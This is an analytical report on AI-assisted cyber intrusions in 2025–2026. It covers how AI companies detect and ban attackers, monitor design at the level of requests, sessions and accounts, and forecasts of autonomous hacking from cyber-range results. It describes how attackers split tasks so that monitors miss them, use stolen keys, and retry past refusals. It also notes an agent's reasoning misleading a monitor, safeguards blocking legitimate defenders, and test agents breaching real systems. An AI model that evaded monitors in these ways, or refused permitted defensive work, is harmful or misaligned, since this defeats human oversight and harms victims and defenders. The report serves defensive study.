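Anthropic did not publish what first drew its attention to the five 2026 intrusion operations it reported. It said it had disrupted each one and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It gave slightly more detail for two of them, saying that it banned the accounts linked to ShinyHunters and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims to limit the damage, and that it banned the Changsha group's accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

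The same report gives more detail about how Anthropic detected propaganda operations. Anthropic found one Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. For the intrusions, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's systems, its staff or an outsider first detected them. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described GTG-20006's attacks through hotel wifi. Anthropic may have found the actor long before that, or Microsoft's work may have helped Anthropic find it.

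Some traffic from three of the five groups also appeared to come from legitimate businesses, because the hacktivist, GTG-50020 and some of the extortionists sent requests with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist's campaign used stolen keys for a month.

### Google's platform and its investigators

Google says it uses classifiers, protections inside the model and the closure of malicious accounts to counter misuse of Gemini. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the company said in September 2026 it had disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and "other assets". Google also used what it had learned in the safety systems for its models. Mitchell does not specify which campaigns these were or how long they had run.

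Google found its three best-known cases through its work as a security company, not through Gemini's logs, and could have found them without ever building a model. Mandiant's investigators traced the six-hour credential theft to a suspected criminal after the attacker had taken thousands of credentials. Google found exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server. It did not think the criminals with the zero-day exploit in May had used Gemini.

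### Campaigns that others caught first

Gambit Security found the Mexican government breaches while testing new ways to observe hackers' activity online, according to Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication. It came across publicly available material that included the attacker's long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Gambit says the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico's electoral institute, which Gambit lists among the victims, said it had not identified any breach.

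According to the first reports, the attack lasted about a month. TechRadar later reported that it ran from late December to mid-February, or about seven weeks.

Anthropic might have noticed the attacks sooner from Claude's responses. Claude called the attacker's instructions to delete logs "red flags", and it occasionally refused requests even after the attacks had begun. Anthropic has not said whether any of its investigators saw these refusals. If nobody reviews a model's refusals, an attacker can keep trying until a request succeeds.

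OpenAI said it had identified the same attacker's attempts to misuse its models, and that the models had refused. It banned the accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. Gambit disputes that the models refused, saying that ChatGPT gave advice on moving through networks and on the risk of detection. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had noticed the attacker before Gambit contacted it.

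No AI company is known to have been first to catch several other campaigns:

- Symantec investigated the attack on the American retailer.
- Unit 42 reported the ten-hour breach and the campaigns in which people installed web shells before handing over to agents.
- TrendAI found the three operations against Japanese organisations.
- OpenAnalysis recovered the sessions in which an attacker used Claude and Codex for real break-ins.
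- Amazon's researchers reported in February 2026 that a small group had broken into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries with widely available AI tools.

The Zhuhai operator's campaign is a partial exception. Unit 42 uncovered it, but OpenAI said it had already disabled an account it believed was connected.

This list does not prove that AI companies' monitoring failed in every case. Some of the attackers may have used open-weight models, which no company can monitor, and TrendAI could not determine which models were used in its cases. During the ten-hour breach, the attacker hijacked the victim's own AI services, so some requests may have looked like the victim's normal use. A company may also have banned an attacker without learning about the break-in, or without telling the public.

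### Breaches that take hours

Anthropic wrote that attackers in its 2026 cases completed some breaches in two to three hours, so detection within two weeks is slow by comparison. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, called two weeks fast for such a complex case, but argued that the real problem was the gap between attack speed and detection speed. SANS supported this with a figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had since corrected, but the argument holds without it.

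Banning an attacker's accounts days after a theft cannot recover the data, but it can stop the attacker from using those accounts against the next victim. How much this helps depends on how long the campaign lasts. A ban after two weeks could have spared some of the hacktivist's 42 targets, because that campaign lasted at least a month, but it would have come too late for the roughly thirty AI companies that GTG-50020 attacked in about four days.

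Companies have even less time to act when an attacker uses AI to write malware, because a ban does not disable a program the attacker has already saved. Anthropic found one Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio, its privacy-preserving tool for analysing how people use Claude. Samples of the developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

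Late detection can still help victims. A company that learns an attacker has its passwords can change them before the attacker returns or sells them. The date when an AI company warned the victims may therefore matter as much as the date of the ban, but Anthropic has published neither for its 2026 intrusion cases.

### Why nobody can calculate a detection rate

A company's detection rate is the share of malicious campaigns on its platform that it caught. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they caught, because they publish only a selection of cases, and the 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail to study. The companies themselves do not know the total, because it includes campaigns they missed. A company that caught 50 campaigns could publish the same threat report whether it missed 5, for a detection rate of 91 percent, or 500, for a rate of 9 percent.

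The published detection times have a related flaw, because they cover only campaigns that somebody detected. A campaign that has run unnoticed for two years would not appear in the data, so the nine months in Vietnam may be less extreme than they look, and any average based on the known cases is likely to be too short.

The companies' threat reports also omit false alarms. Some legitimate security work looks like an attack, such as scanning networks, writing exploits and testing stolen passwords. A company could catch every attacker by flagging everyone who mentions hacking, but its investigators would then spend nearly all their time on innocent customers. Without the number of false alarms, a high detection rate would not show that a system works well.

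Campaigns that outsiders discover could show roughly what share of attackers an AI company misses, if the company published whether it had already found each one. On the present record, OpenAI had caught at least part of the Zhuhai operation, while Anthropic is not known to have caught the attacker in Mexico before Gambit did. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. In both, the attackers also left their files in the open, and people that careless may be easier for AI companies to catch.

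A different kind of documented miss occurred in Anthropic's own tests. The company did not begin reviewing its test records until 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. The protections that apply to customers were switched off in those tests, so the delay is weak evidence about how many criminals Anthropic misses.

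## Designing monitoring for misuse by agents

The scaffolding used in the 2025 espionage campaign divided each attack into small tasks, and Anthropic wrote that every one "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". A monitor that checked the tasks one at a time could have classified each one correctly and still missed the attack. Agents make this problem more common because they turn one goal into thousands of commands, most of which system administrators also use.

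*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies images to another folder, which could be a backup or theft. The command is the same in both cases. The study's monitor was better at telling them apart when it could also read the agent's reasoning. But reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Mythos 5 described real systems as a simulation.

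### Requests, sessions, accounts and linked accounts

The invented attack on a freight company is easier to recognise when a monitor covers more than a single request. A request to list the machines on a network could come from any administrator. The whole session shows the agent mapping the network, trying passwords it found and copying files, which fits either a theft or an authorised penetration test. The account's history might show the same sequence at four other companies that week, with no sign of a client. If another member of the group sorts the stolen files on a second account, only a monitor that links the two accounts can cover the whole operation.

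| Unit | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A chance to block harmful output before anyone receives it | Does not show what the output is for |
| Session | The order of the steps and the agent's reactions to results | Misses work that continues in another session |
| Account | Repeated attempts, long campaigns, many unrelated targets | Treats everyone who uses a company's account as one person |
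| Linked accounts | Work that one operator has divided up | Wrong links merge strangers, and missing links split one operator |

Repeated attempts are a good reason to monitor whole accounts rather than only single requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests written to get around its training, in a test without the product's protective classifiers. If ten such attempts succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 59 percent chance of at least one getting through. A monitor that checks each request separately doesn't connect the ten attempts, but one that tracks the account can flag a user whom the model keeps refusing.

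Even monitoring that looks at whole accounts can miss misuse spread across many of them. Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account a day, which looks like casual use. Moonshot was serving Claude's answers to its own customers and collecting training data, not breaking into networks, but an intrusion divided among many accounts would be equally hard to detect from any one of them.

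Linking accounts can mistake several operators for one. Anthropic found that some accounts it had traced to the Chinese company Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same middlemen served all three. A monitor that attributed all activity on those accounts to one operator would have combined the activities of rival companies.

### Tests of monitors that read a whole sequence

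In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much more misuse a monitor catches when it reads more of a conversation. They built 582 conversations in which a user divides a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests and an agent carries them out, along with 583 harmless conversations. When allowed to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless conversations, a monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78 percent of the harmful ones, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96 percent.

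The monitors were much worse at timing their warnings. A warning counted as timely if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the action that completed the user's goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave timely warnings in only 33 to 50 percent of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the badly timed warnings came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself.

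The harm an early warning can do depends on how the company responds. If the company ends the conversation, an innocent customer may lose a day's work. If it only watches the account more closely, an early warning is better than one that arrives on time, because attackers have completed some breaches in two to three hours.

Pramod and colleagues also found that what a monitor judges can matter more than how much it reads. In a separate test, where the harmful instructions came from material the agent read, such as an email, a monitor that looked for harmful intent in the whole conversation did little better than chance. A monitor that read the same conversation but rated the agent's latest action separated harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly. This is a reason to judge actions in intrusion cases too, where operators lie about their purpose. The espionage group, for instance, told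 Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms.

These results are probably better than a company would get in practice. One open-weight model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated every tool, and the main tests did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor. The sequences were also very short compared with the thousands of requests in the espionage campaign.

Research on monitoring across conversations and accounts is less encouraging. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that compares many separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but people who split a harmful task into parts could still often get past it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that effective protection needs additional measures, such as a reliable way to link identities, which take away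 some of users' access and privacy.

Researchers have also studied how to detect model extraction, which means copying a model's abilities by sending it large numbers of queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tested whether each batch of traffic, taken as a whole, differed from earlier harmless traffic. This worked for single users and for mixed traffic from many users. But *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) warns that tests of this kind contain far more misuse than real traffic does. In its own tests, attackers made up 14 to 50 percent of each batch, while real shares are orders of magnitude lower. The study used public chat records and relied on internet addresses to guess which messages came from the same person. A better test would need logs that only AI companies hold.

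### What Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. By June 2026, it had also expanded its use of probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Guru and colleagues wrote that the probes now cover the techniques most closely associated with high-risk accounts. Anthropic is also developing signals for behaviour that technique lists leave out, such as an agent carrying out many steps or changing its approach by itself.

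Anthropic blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive. It divides the blocked requests into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw, which defenders also need to do. Security professionals can apply to have the dual-use blocks relaxed through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels since October.

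| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

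Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data stay off limits at every level.

OpenAI uses a fast classifier to scan every Astra conversation for cyber or biological topics. The classifier passes anything relevant to a second model, which reasons about the content and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to monitor the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

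OpenAI also assesses cyber risk "at the operation and campaign level", because a user can combine permissible steps from several sessions, accounts and products. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that accounts OpenAI considers higher risk get a model that refuses more, and that its monitors take in more context for those users. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it first identifies an account as higher risk. If it relies mainly on single conversations, an operator whose conversations each look harmless may never trigger the monitoring that uses more context.

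OpenAI checks the government identity documents of individuals who seek verified access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to sign in, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to get one. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* forbids members to resell their access or pass it on to customers.

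### A hundred attackers among a million accounts

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones would flag 99 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones.

The detector catches 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent accounts, which is 9,999. So only 99 of the 10,098 flagged accounts, or about 1 percent, are malicious. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about a hundred innocent customers for each attacker.

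Now suppose the company runs a second check of equal quality on the flagged accounts.

| Stage | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second check, fully independent | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Second check, repeating half of the false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

An independent second check raises the malicious share to about half, which a team of investigators could handle. Real checks are not independent, because they usually rely on the same evidence. An authorised penetration tester runs the same commands as an intruder, so two classifiers that read those commands are likely to make the same mistake. The difference is the client's permission, which may be in a contract that neither classifier sees. The classifiers also tend to miss the same attackers, so the figure of 98 is optimistic too. In the last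 row, the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, and the malicious share rises only from 1 to 2 percent.

A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence from the first, such as a victim's report, a list of known criminal servers or proof of the customer's identity. In biology, OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap between the model's refusals and its classifiers by training them separately. This may help, but both still judge the same conversation.

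The example shows another benefit of verified access. If the owners of 900,000 of the innocent accounts had proved their identity and purpose, the company could exclude those accounts and run the detector on the other 100,000. It would still catch 99 attackers but wrongly flag only 999 accounts, so 9 percent of the flagged accounts would be malicious. This works only if attackers can't get verified or take over a verified account.

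Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a much higher false-alarm rate of 10 percent. At that rate, and with the best monitors' catch rate of about 96 percent, only about one in a thousand flagged accounts in the invented population would be malicious. The comparison is rough because their rates apply to conversations, not accounts, but it shows that a flag from a monitor with a high benchmark score can be useless as grounds for a ban.

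A company therefore needs responses that suit weak evidence. OpenAI lists several, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking and an invitation to apply for trusted access, with suspensions and bans for cases of higher concern. A person who spent half an hour on each of the 10,098 accounts would need about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, so automated review has to remove most of the false alarms first. To stop the fastest attacks, it has to do this within hours.

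### Attackers behind paying customers

An API key is a password that lets a customer's software use an AI model. When criminals use a stolen key, their activity appears to the AI company under the paying customer's account. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

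Anthropic describes three benefits of stealing keys: the thief can resell them, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the victim. Many of the signals that an account monitor uses then fail, because the account has a genuine owner, a payment history and a lot of innocent traffic. A sudden change in the account's activity may still reveal the thief, but activity at a company with hundreds of developers changes all the time.

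When an attacker uses a business's stolen key, banning the account stops the attack but also cuts off the business. OpenAI lets businesses attach a user identifier to each request, so that it can act against one user instead of the whole business. This works better against a dishonest user than against someone with a stolen key, who can omit the identifier or invent one.

Shorter-lived keys are a better response to theft. Anthropic allows members with Defense Access to use only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow them to use keys at all. A seven-day limit would have cut the three-week case to a week at most, unless the attackers could also have stolen the replacement key. But these rules cover only people who join the programme, and the careless customers whose keys criminals find in public code are probably the least likely to join.

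Resellers create a related problem. They buy or steal access and sell it on, so one account may carry the work of many unrelated people. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Attackers may then have used those customers' accounts to hide their own activity, without the customers' knowledge.

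### Work divided between companies

When an operator uses several companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence. In the clearest example, a fraud case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic wrote that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", and it gave the other companies the details relevant to them.

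Companies mostly share indicators of compromise, which help another company find the same operator if the operator hasn't changed them. To recognise a different operator who works in the same way, companies need a common description of behaviour, but Guru and colleagues found no identifiers in ATT&CK for autonomous actions, such as an agent deciding in real time to change course.

Two companies could therefore exchange complete lists of techniques without either learning that the other's case ran unattended. A more useful record would include the longest stretch without human input, the points at which the system waited for approval, and whether a person or the system recovered from errors. Companies would need to define these the same way, or they would repeat the confusion over the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

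Even with a better vocabulary, there are limits to sharing information between companies. To show that two accounts at different companies belong to the same operator, the companies have to compare customer information, and most of those customers have done nothing wrong. Sharing only confirmed cases avoids much of this problem, but it comes too late to reveal an operator whose work looks harmless at each company.

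### Models that nobody monitors

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no AI company can monitor its use, and the attacker can also remove the model's refusals. A company that hosts such a model for customers can still monitor how they use it.

A monitored model's abilities can also spread to unmonitored models trained on its answers. Anthropic found that this training can give a model dangerous cyber abilities even when few of the answers concern hacking. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model.

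Strict monitoring will drive some attackers to open-weight models, but they will give up some capability by switching as long as the best open-weight models remain months behind the best closed ones. The operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases stole keys and created fraudulent accounts, which suggests that they valued access to Claude. Monitoring can therefore delay attackers' use of the newest abilities, though not prevent it permanently, and defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws.

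### Defenders whom the safeguards block

Safeguards against attackers also stop people who are responding to attacks. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In a smaller case, a writer for the security website AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code which files a piece of malware searched and where it sent the stolen data. The malware targeted Claude Code users, but the request ended in a policy warning and a link to the verification programme.

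In OpenAI's tests, verification made a large difference to how many security requests Astra completed. The model completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with its ordinary safeguards, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, the access level for verified defenders. Defenders use these exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

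Verified access answers this objection for defenders who apply in advance. It is less useful to a small company that has just discovered an intruder, since even a two-day decision is too slow for a breach that takes ten hours. Some organisations may not qualify at all. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for refusal, including the laws of the organisation's country and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. A hospital refused because of its country's laws may need help as much as one in the United States.

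Companies could reduce the harm by allowing more analysis of malware and logs while keeping strict limits on commands against live systems. The boundary would sometimes be hard to draw, because a defender may need to run an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. But explaining what a captured program does helps an attacker much less than breaking into a network for them.

### Customers' privacy

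Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The wider the unit of monitoring, the more data a company has to store and compare. A monitor that checks individual requests can discard each message after checking it, but one that checks whole accounts needs weeks of history.

Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control. OpenAI's trusted access does not by default include a promise to retain no data. Defenders therefore give up some privacy to use the tools, and their data may include details of their clients' weaknesses.

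People who never chose to use an AI company's product can also end up in its records. When Anthropic investigated the Chinese companies that relayed requests to Claude, it found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of their users, many of whom probably did not know that Anthropic had received their data.

The best reply to this objection is to collect less about most people. A company can run quick automated checks on everyone, keep longer histories only where there is some evidence of risk, and limit which employees can read them. This makes detection less reliable, because the history that would have exposed a patient attacker may be gone by the time the company becomes suspicious. A company that promises customers both complete privacy and reliable detection of long campaigns probably can't deliver both.

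### Checking what the companies claim

Outsiders can do little to check whether any of these safeguards work. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on difficult real conversations, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, so the monitor's score does not measure what share of real campaigns it catches.

Independent testing answers part of this objection. Anthropic gave testers from the American and British governments details of its safeguards, direct access to classifier scores, and versions of its models with and without protection. OpenAI gave four private companies a test connection that showed which safeguard had blocked a request. None of the companies found a way past Astra's safeguards that met OpenAI's threshold for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new weaknesses, which it then addressed.

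Such tests measure how hard it is to get a harmful answer, not how long a campaign could run before someone noticed it. An authorised team could measure that by attacking its own practice network through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the staff who watch for misuse. The company would then have to publish how many of these exercises it caught, how long each took to detect, and how many innocent customers its monitors flagged over the same period.

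## Forecasting autonomous attack capability from tests and incidents

Forecasters have evidence about autonomous attacks from tests, in which researchers give a model a target and record how far it gets on its own, and from incidents, which show what attackers have done with the models available to them. By December 2026, models under test were completing whole attacks on well-secured simulated networks. No public account shows an AI agent used by criminals or spies completing an equivalent attack on a real network without human help.

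### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Length means the time a skilled person would need, however quickly the model works. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time people on a range of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model that completes nearly every ten-minute task, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the ten-hour tasks has a 50 percent horizon of two hours.

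METR's latest figures show the fastest growth so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

Other researchers have applied the method to hacking. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five sets of security tasks and found that the best models of July 2025 completed six-minute tasks half the time. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, put newer models at roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI focuses on a stricter success rate of 80 percent in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability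 advancing?*

| Tasks and date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software (METR), March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Hacking (Peters), July 2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Hacking (AISI), November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking (AISI), February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Hacking (Lyptus), models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Largely software (METR), November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

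These rates are easier to compare than the horizons they are based on. Going from six minutes to three hours in less than a year would be a thirtyfold rise, far faster than either study's trend, so much of the difference must come from the tasks and methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar pattern in METR's data. Changing how the analysis treated the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

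The data are thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for intrusions. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. AISI has six tasks that long.

AISI's estimates also went out of date quickly. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take almost five doublings, or 39 months at the pace AISI estimated in November 2025 and 23 months at the pace it estimated in February. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the long tasks every time. Six tasks are too few to measure a horizon precisely, but the results show that both estimates were too slow for the newest models.

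The success rate an attacker needs from an agent depends on the attacker. A criminal with hundreds of small targets can profit from an agent that succeeds one time in twenty, while a spy targeting one ministry needs an agent that succeeds much more often.

### Simulated company networks

Time horizons are measured on separate tasks, but an intrusion links many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By May, a newer version had completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

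AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the practices experts recommend to defenders, and did not deliberately add a way in. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

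| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But chance can't reasonably explain the difference between the two Astra models' results and those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

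The underlying skills probably improved less suddenly than the jump from no successes to all successes suggests. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in 3 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it in 72 percent. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but when an attack has many steps, a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the rate of success.

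The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. These skills allow an agent to recover from errors without human help.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the ability to carry out a whole attack.

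The evidence is more mixed on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of Easy challenges, 30 percent of Medium and 39 percent of Hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

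### What the tests leave out

AISI described the networks in its two earlier ranges as undefended. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but a real defence also includes a security team that can notice an intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords. An attack that takes 15 hours gives the team time to do this.

A test that scores only success does not penalize an agent for noisy activity that could cost a real intruder their access. Martin reported that the NCSC considers the agent frameworks attackers now use easy to detect, though it warned that future ones may prioritize stealth. An agent that had to limit its scans and wait between attempts would work more slowly and have to judge which risks were worth taking.

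AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an attacker using a commercial model has to get past. A cyber range supplies the target and the goal, while a real attacker must choose a victim, decide what is worth stealing and turn it into money or intelligence.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. When AISI measures time horizons, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. According to a summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning one model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress measured in the study, that gain would otherwise take about ten months. Part of the gain may come from giving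 the model a second try.

Many real networks are also easier targets than Zero Energy, so a model can threaten the organisations that run them without being able to beat a hardened network. Martin noted in September that in most of the intrusions during AI companies' own tests, the models got in by basic means such as exposed passwords.

Tests that measure only attackers cannot predict the balance between attack and defence. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* makes this point about its own findings. In its study, even people with some security background struggled with the harder hacking challenges when they had eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. But the same agents may also help defenders find and fix flaws first, which the challenges don't measure because they have no defender.

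### What incidents add, and how they mislead

Incidents reflect the effects of defenders, safeguards and human motives, which tests omit, but their number depends on adoption as well as capability. If a good attack framework becomes free to download, attacks can multiply in a month when no model improves. Models can also improve without a rise in attacks, because criminals who already make enough money from stolen passwords have little reason to learn a new system.

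Reports also appear well after the events they describe. Unit 42 reported the agent's 7 May session in Zhuhai on 30 July, and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes activity that the company had stopped as early as December 2025. A forecaster who dates events by their publication will place each advance weeks to most of a year too late.

Novel incidents are more likely to be reported, which makes autonomy look more common than it is. However, attackers who run open-weight models privately may not appear in the public record at all.

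The best evidence that incidents lag behind capability is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, although Mythos Preview had completed AISI's range in April, four months before the report's coverage period ended. The reported cases therefore show what attackers could do with models less capable than the best at the time.

How far behind they were is harder to establish. Anthropic's strong safeguards on Mythos may have kept attackers out, or some may have used it without Anthropic noticing. If safeguards explain the gap, it could close quickly once a comparable model without them is available. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months. If that lag also applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it by about May 2027. The date could be earlier, because GPT-6 Astra solved it before GPT-6.2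 Astra existed. This is a rough projection from one model's lag on much shorter tasks, but anyone can check it by running the range again.

### Why a few "firsts" cannot fix a rate

In September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, whose operators approved the attack at certain points. Google reported exploit_agent, which launched exploits without approval, 14 months later. This gap is not enough to conclude that attackers need about 14 months to move up a level of autonomy.

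Suppose another attacker had run an unattended system six months before Google's report and nobody had noticed. The actual gap would be eight months, and a forecaster who used it would expect the next step almost twice as soon. One missing case changes the forecast that much because the estimate is based on only one interval.

The missing case has a partial precedent. In May 2026, six months before Google's announcement, the agent in Zhuhai attacked systems without recorded approval, but it did not gain access to any of them.

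| Starting point | End point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic detected GTG-1002, September 2025 | Google reported exploit_agent, November 2026 | 14 months |
| Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, November 2025 | Google reported exploit_agent, November 2026 | 12 months |
| Anthropic detected GTG-1002, September 2025 | OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, July 2026 | 10 months |
| Anthropic detected GTG-1002, September 2025 | The agent in Zhuhai attacked without approval, May 2026 | 8 months |

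Even exact dates would not help much. If steps like these came at random but at a constant average rate, a single gap of 14 months would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average gap of anywhere from 4 months to 46 years. Nobody can say, either, whether it is a bigger advance for human operators to stop approving break-ins or to stop choosing victims, so "one level in 14 months" does not measure a rate of progress the way a doubling time does.

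The choice of end point also depends on definitions. The consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) took the Hugging Face intrusion in July as proof that autonomous cyber operations had arrived. It also cited reports that, by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country. Three months after that, Google announced a case it described as a first.

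### How earlier forecasts turned out

In May 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* predicted that "in the near future" AI attackers would run "full campaigns, end-to-end with minimal human direction". Four months later, Anthropic caught GTG-1002 doing most of this, with humans approving some steps, and by 2026 it was describing operations that ran for hours or days with minimal input. The forecast was right about the direction, but it gave no deadline that could prove it wrong and no limit on how many approvals count as "minimal".

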